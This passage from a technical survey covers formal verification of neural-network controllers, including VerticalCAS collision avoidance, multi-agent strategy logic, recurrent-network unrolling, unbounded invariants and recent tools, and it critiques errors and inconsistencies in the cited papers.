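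This simplification was avoidable for safety properties. The solver searches for one bad path, so a single real variable between g/4 and g/3 could represent the pilot's choice without branching. Only properties that must hold on some path, rather than on every path, need a finite list of choices, because the program for them contains a copy of every outcome.

The tests also leave gaps between starting states, because they cover a continuous range of altitudes but only separate climb rates, such as −19.5 and −22.5 ft/s. They check the separation only once a second, so they can miss a smaller separation between checks. At a descent of 21.7 ft/s and a steady acceleration of g/4, the separation would be 101.7 feet after two seconds and 100.1 after three, but about 99.8 at its lowest point in between.

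Both versions of the paper also give the advised climb rates in feet per second, but the intended unit must be feet per minute, because 1,500 ft/s is faster than sound. The correct value is then 25 ft/s. If the model compares the pilot's climb rate with 1,500 instead of 25, the pilot never complies and keeps accelerating. This doesn't change the three-second violation, but it could affect results for later seconds.

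Numerical error matters less here. Gurobi, which VenMAS also uses, accepts a constraint as satisfied if it is off by no more than one millionth, and the group relied on Gurobi to deal with other rounding problems. An error that small could not have caused the violation above, which misses the limit by more than two feet. (The 2020 version gives the separation as 97.719 feet, slightly less than its own equations allow.) Numerical error is more dangerous when two advisories have almost the same score, because a tiny error can change which one is chosen, and the runs can then diverge widely. Replaying a counterexample can expose this, as it can the surrogate's errors, but a proof can't be checked this way.

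### The competition

VenMAS competed in ARCH-COMP 2020, part of a yearly "friendly competition" for tools that verify computer-controlled physical systems. VerticalCAS was one of the new problems that year. Tools that could not handle all three of the pilot's choices could assume a single one, such as the worst. According to Imperial College London's *Results of the ARCH-COMP20 are out!* (2020), VenMAS solved five of eight benchmarks. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*, count seven benchmarks, perhaps because some came with several controllers. They declined to rank the four tools, partly because the developers had run them on their own machines.

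VenMAS was no longer competing by 2022, when *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) listed CORA, POLAR, JuliaReach and NNV as the participants. The category's eighth edition, in 2026, had 12 benchmarks and ran all tools on the same hardware. VerticalCAS is still one of the benchmarks, but *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) mentions VenMAS only as a past participant. The current tools are CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. All four compute sets that contain every reachable state but may also contain unreachable ones, so they lack the completeness that the Imperial group aimed for.

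### Several agents

Later in 2020, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues extended the method to several agents in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*. Each agent uses a network to perceive its surroundings and ordinary programmed rules to decide which actions it may take. A self-driving car can work this way, with a network interpreting camera images and a conventional program steering. At every step, all agents simultaneously take a permitted action of their choice. The environment changes, and the networks observe the new state.

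With several agents, it matters who controls which choice. The group uses a bounded form of alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what a coalition of agents can bring about:

- *⟪Γ⟫Xᵏ φ* means that the agents in group Γ can make φ true after *k* steps, whatever the others do.
- *⟦Γ⟧Xᵏ φ* means that the agents in Γ cannot prevent φ from being true after *k* steps, because the others have an answer to whatever they do.

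Rock-paper-scissors shows why these differ. Every throw loses to another, so a player who throws first cannot prevent a loss. But no single throw wins against everything, so the opponent cannot force a win when both throw at once.

In the experiments, both aircraft use VerticalCAS, with larger networks of seven hidden layers of 45 units. The aircraft start within the 100-foot limit, one descending at 5 ft/s and the other, the intruder, climbing at the same rate. Every second, each pilot chooses between two accelerations. The group asked whether the first pilot can ensure a safe separation after *k* seconds, and whether the intruder is unable to prevent it.

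A positive answer to the first question would show that a good choice of acceleration exists in every situation, but the pilot may not have the information to recognise it. The pilot's own state contains only the aircraft's climb rate and the latest advisory, whereas in the logic the choice can depend on the whole situation, including the intruder's position and speed. Akintunde and colleagues state that they use this "non-uniform" kind of strategy, which they take from an earlier model checker.

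When the intruder started about 50 or 90 feet above, the monolithic program settled both questions for a five-second horizon in under ten seconds of computing time. When the intruder started 10 feet above or 30 feet below, the program reached the one-hour computing limit at a four-second horizon. The compositional procedure did not settle either question beyond three seconds from any starting position.

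The reason is the number of programs that the group's encoding rules produce. The first pilot's question requires 4 programs for one second, 64 for two, 16,384 for three and more than a billion for four, while the intruder's requires 2, 8, 128 and 32,768. At three seconds, the compositional procedure therefore answered the intruder's question from all four starts, but the first pilot's from only one. Akintunde and colleagues concluded that the method can verify small systems and named scalability as its main challenge.

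## Agents with memory, and guarantees without a time limit

In 2019 Akintunde and colleagues extended the method from memoryless agents to agents controlled by recurrent networks. The extended method also allows for agents that observe only part of the environment's state, such as a pendulum's angle but not its speed.

### Unrolling the memory

The hidden units of a recurrent network hold its memory. At each step, every hidden unit adds the weighted new observation to the weighted old memory and applies ReLU. For example, if a network has one hidden unit, a memory that starts at 0 and weights that all equal 1, an observation of 3 changes the memory to 3, and a second observation of −2 changes it to 1.

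Akintunde and colleagues "unroll" such a network into a feed-forward one that receives the whole sequence at once and has a hidden layer for each step. In the example, the first layer computes 3 and passes the −2 on unchanged, and the second layer adds them to get 1. The result is an ordinary ReLU network, so the encoding with switches from the 2018 paper applies to it.

The equivalence requires the −2 to pass through the first layer unchanged, as the paper's verbal description says it does. But the paper's formal definition applies ReLU to every unit in a hidden layer, which would turn the −2 into 0 and the final result into 3. Under this definition, the theorem fails for some sequences with negative observations, such as a pendulum leaning left. The theorem would hold if the units that carry values forward were exempt from ReLU.

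Unrolling has two versions. Input on Start multiplies all observations by the input weights in the first layer and carries the products forward. Input on Demand carries the raw observations forward and multiplies each one by the weights only when it is needed. With 16 hidden units and an observation of two numbers, each waiting observation occupies 16 units under Input on Start and two under Input on Demand.

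In both versions, the number of variables grows with the cube of the number of steps, while for memoryless agents it grows in proportion to the number of steps. This is because a run of eight steps needs a separate network for each decision. The network for the eighth decision has eight hidden layers, and the early layers have to carry all the later observations. At eight steps, Input on Start needed 11,130 variables and Input on Demand needed 4,970.

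### What the pendulum times measure

RNSVerify, the tool that implements the method, analysed a pendulum controller with 16 hidden units that could only push with a torque of −1 or 1. The controller observed both angle and velocity, so the task did not require memory. The pendulum started in the same range of states as in the longer 2018 tests, from upright and at rest to leaning and moving slightly right. The property required that after *n* steps the pendulum leaned no further left than a given limit.

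For three steps and a limit of π/70, RNSVerify returned a run that starts upright and at rest. The agent pushes left three times, and the pendulum ends at an angle of −0.046 with a velocity of −0.472. The true pendulum equations give almost the same result:

| Step | Torque | Velocity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.150 | −0.0075 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.306 | −0.0228 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.473 | −0.0464 |

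The limit is −0.0449, so this is a violation, though a narrow one. A single push to the right at any of the three steps would have avoided it.

Akintunde and colleagues write that Input on Demand performs better than Input on Start in all cases, but in their table it is slightly slower in some cases at two and three steps. With a limit of π/50 at two steps, for example, Input on Demand took 0.244 seconds and Input on Start took 0.138. The largest difference is at eight steps with a limit of π/10, where Input on Start took 693.2 seconds and Input on Demand took 0.689.

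That thousandfold gap almost certainly comes from finding a failure rather than proving safety. The pendulum moves furthest left when it starts upright at rest and the controller only pushes left. It then reaches −0.248 after seven steps and −0.334 after eight, and the limit is −π/10, or about −0.314. So no controller with these two torques could break the limit within seven steps, but one that keeps pushing left breaks it at the eighth. The rest of the table fits the same calculation. From four steps on, Input on Demand took less than a second exactly where constant left pushes would break the limit, and between 2 and 32 seconds everywhere else. The slower cases are proofs, but any controller would satisfy the properties they prove. Input on Demand was at most about five times faster than Input on Start in those cases.

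### The scaling record

The 2019 paper concludes that the tool "scales well with the number of steps". In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), Carr, Jansen and Topcu objected that such solver-based methods scale exponentially in the number of variables and work only for ReLU networks.

Carr and colleagues instead replace the network with a finite-state controller, a table that lists an action and a next memory state for each combination of memory state and observation. They insert a small extra network that rounds the memory to a few numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, so three numbers allow at most 27 memory states. They then run the modified network many times and record its transitions in the table. An existing model checker can analyse this controller together with a finite model of the environment. If the property fails, they allow more memory states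 or retrain the network on the failures. They report that the method was up to three orders of magnitude faster than established planning methods. However, the guarantee covers only the extracted controller, so an engineer would have to deploy the table instead of the original network. The method also requires a finite environment, which rules out a pendulum with continuous angles.

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids unrolling by treating the network's memory as part of the system's state. Each step needs only one copy of the network, which takes the previous step's memory as an input, so the program grows in proportion to the number of steps. The encoding also handles networks with several recurrent layers and environments with several possible outcomes. The three-page paper has no experiments, but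 Hosseini and colleagues tested the encoding in 2025 against RNSVerify and their own newer method.

The test used Lunar Lander, a practice task in which a spacecraft has to land in the wind, and a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property limits the lander's tilt after a given number of steps. These are the times in seconds for a limit of π/30:

| Steps | RNSVerify (2019) | Recursive encoding (2023) | 2025 method |
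|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 2 | 195.3 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1,728.7 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

On a 16-core workstation with 256 GB of memory, RNSVerify took five times as long for five steps as for four and timed out at six. The 2019 tests used only a laptop processor with 4 GB. So "scales well" held at most for small networks and short runs. The recursive encoding accounts for most of the later improvement. Hosseini and colleagues describe their own further speed-up at larger step counts as around an order of magnitude, but their table shows a factor of 3.5 to 4 at ten steps.

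### Fast bounds first, exact solving second

The 2025 method starts with bound propagation, extended to cover the agent's memory and the environment as well as the network. If these limits already prove the property, no solver is needed. Hosseini and colleagues show where this fails with a small network that has two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, each between 0 and 1:

*y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)*

*y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)*

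*new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + old z)*

The output *z* starts at 0. Bound propagation gives a range of 0 to 1 for *y₁* and 0 to 2 for *y₂*. The largest value of *y₁ − y₂* then seems to be 1, so the upper limit on *z* is 1, 2 and 3 after the first three steps. This proves that *z* is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three.

In fact *z* is always 0, because *y₁* is 1 only when *x₁* is 0 and *x₂* is 1, and then *y₂* is also 1. Bound propagation loses this connection because it treats *y₁* and *y₂* as independent, whereas a MILP represents both in terms of the same inputs.

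When the limits are inconclusive, the method builds the exact program but still uses them. Here *x₁ + x₂* is never negative, so the ReLU in *y₂* has no effect and needs no switch.

### Dropping the time limit

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) introduced the first method for proving that a neural controller keeps a system safe for unlimited time. The method applies to feed-forward networks. Like the Imperial group's 2018 procedure without a step limit, it collects reachable states until a further step adds nothing new. But it encloses them in simple shapes that may also contain unreachable states, which can help the collection stop growing.

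The shape of the sets affects which controllers can be proved safe. In a cruise-control problem, both cars drive on forever, so a set that tracks their positions keeps growing. Bacci and colleagues chose a shape that tracks only the gap between the cars. With such hand-made shapes they proved 20 of 22 cruise controllers safe, but only 5 of 22 when the controller's observations contained small errors. For the cart and pole, they proved 4 of 6 controllers safe with time steps of 0.001 seconds and 3 of 6 with steps of 0.02 seconds. Standard boxes and octagons failed on every cart-pole controller. Unlike the Imperial group, they enclosed the non-linear equations instead of approximating them, so their proofs don't depend on a surrogate environment.

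Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 paper extended guarantees without a time limit to recurrent networks by checking a single step. They compute every action the agent could choose in any safe state, with any memory it could have. If none of these actions can lead out of the set of safe states, a system that starts safe stays safe forever. They say it is straightforward to show that the computed actions include every possible one, but they don't give the proof.

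The check is strict. A pole that leans almost to the limit and is falling fast will leave the safe set whatever the agent does, so the algorithm returns "false" even if no run from the allowed starting states ever reaches that state. Hosseini and Lomuscio argue only for soundness, so a "false" means that the proof attempt failed, not that the property has been refuted.

### Loops and invariants

The 2025 method covers linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements about runs, in full. It includes "always", "eventually" and nested statements such as "eventually reaches the target and then always stays there". Because no algorithm can settle every such question, Hosseini and colleagues combine three partial procedures:

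| Procedure | "Always safe" | "Eventually at the goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Search up to a fixed number of steps | can refute | can prove |
| Lasso search | no use | can refute |
| Inductive invariant | can prove | can refute |

A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state, with the agent's memory the same as before, without having reached the goal. The system can repeat this loop forever, so the goal is not guaranteed. Searching for lassos requires exact solving, because a set that includes unreachable states could contain a loop that the system can't follow.

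As printed, however, the lasso algorithm has an error. It checks whether some state is reachable at two different times, but not whether the same run visits it twice. Suppose a number starts anywhere between 0 and 1, grows by 1 at every step, and must eventually reach 10. Every run reaches 10, but 1 is both a possible starting state and the state one step after 0, so the algorithm reports a loop and wrongly declares the property false. Requiring both visits to belong to the same run would fix this, and the MILP encoding can express that requirement.

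An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains all starting states and that the system can never leave. If every state in it is safe, the system is always safe. Hosseini and colleagues look for one in two ways. The first method collects reachable states, as in the 2018 work, and gives the smallest invariant if the collection stops growing. The second starts with every state the environment and memory could have and follows them all forward until only safe states remain. The first few steps from the real starting states then need a separate check.

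The answer is often "unknown". For example, none of the three procedures can prove that an environment that starts at 1 and keeps halving its state never reaches 0. Collecting its reachable states never ends. If the second way begins with all numbers from 0 to 1, the set shrinks at every step but always contains 0. The set of positive numbers up to 1 would be a suitable invariant, but neither way finds it.

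### Cart-pole, pendulum and several agents

In the 2025 cart-pole test, the agent observes the cart's position and the pole's angle but neither speed, so memory is useful. The cart starts in the centre with the pole upright. It must always stay within 1 of the centre, and the angle must never exceed a limit, which ranged from π/40 to π/10. (The printed formula limits the angle on one side only, so a pole leaning the other way would not violate it.)

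Hosseini and colleagues refuted all four limits for a network with one layer of 16 units, each in under three seconds. For a network with two layers of 16 units, they report proving all four in 5.3 to 11.7 seconds, and conclude that it keeps the pole balanced indefinitely. For one layer of 32 units, they report a proof for π/40 in 41.3 seconds. The search timed out for π/30 and π/10, and ran for more than two hours on π/20 without finding an invariant.

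These results are inconsistent. A pole whose angle never exceeds π/40 never exceeds π/10 either, so the one proof for the 32-unit network would also prove the other three limits. The search should also have found the same invariant each time, because the reachable states don't depend on the limit. Three of the two-layer results are puzzling too. They come from the second way of finding invariants, at the first step of the search. At that step the printed algorithm succeeds only if every state of the environment is safe, but the environment includes cart positions up to 4.8. The claim of indefinite balance therefore needs an independent check. The claim also concerns a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart-pole equations, whose errors can build up indefinitely.

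The pendulum test checked whether the agent always swings the pendulum up eventually. Hosseini and colleagues found that the smallest of three networks, with 10 units, performed worst. With the two-layer network, the search timed out on three of the four target heights. The pendulum starts in an uncertain position, so the error in the lasso algorithm could affect any refutations in this test.

Hosseini and colleagues tested multiple agents on a task in which two agents should cover two landmarks, or four agents four landmarks, without colliding. Each agent had a network with two layers of 8 units and could start anywhere in a square. One property requires the first agent to reach a landmark and stay there, and the other only requires it to keep coming back to one. Each "always" or "eventually" in these properties is limited to at most nine steps. They report that the first property holds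 and the second fails, which is impossible because an agent that stays at a landmark also satisfies the second. They may have swapped the labels. The solving time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

### Work since 2025

More recent methods mostly either limit the time horizon or give up exactness. CLIPPER, the fast tool by Akinwande and colleagues, works with a fixed time horizon and a controller without memory. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) returns to recurrent controllers. It uses hybrid zonotopes, sets described with both real and binary variables, to follow the system forward from its starting states or backward from a target set.

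*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines which memories an agent could have when it arrives in a given situation. Formal methods usually enclose these memories in boxes, which can include many that never occur. The paper proposes measuring the share of possible histories that lead to a violation. It proves that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, so it uses probabilistic estimates.

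*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, describes another way to get guarantees without a time limit, called VerSAILLE, which starts from the physics instead of the network. An engineer first uses a proof assistant to show that a set of permitted actions keeps the system safe forever, whatever controller chooses among them. A verifier for single networks then checks that the network always chooses a permitted action. If it does, the guarantee applies to the network, and nobody has to analyse the closed loop step by step. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance.
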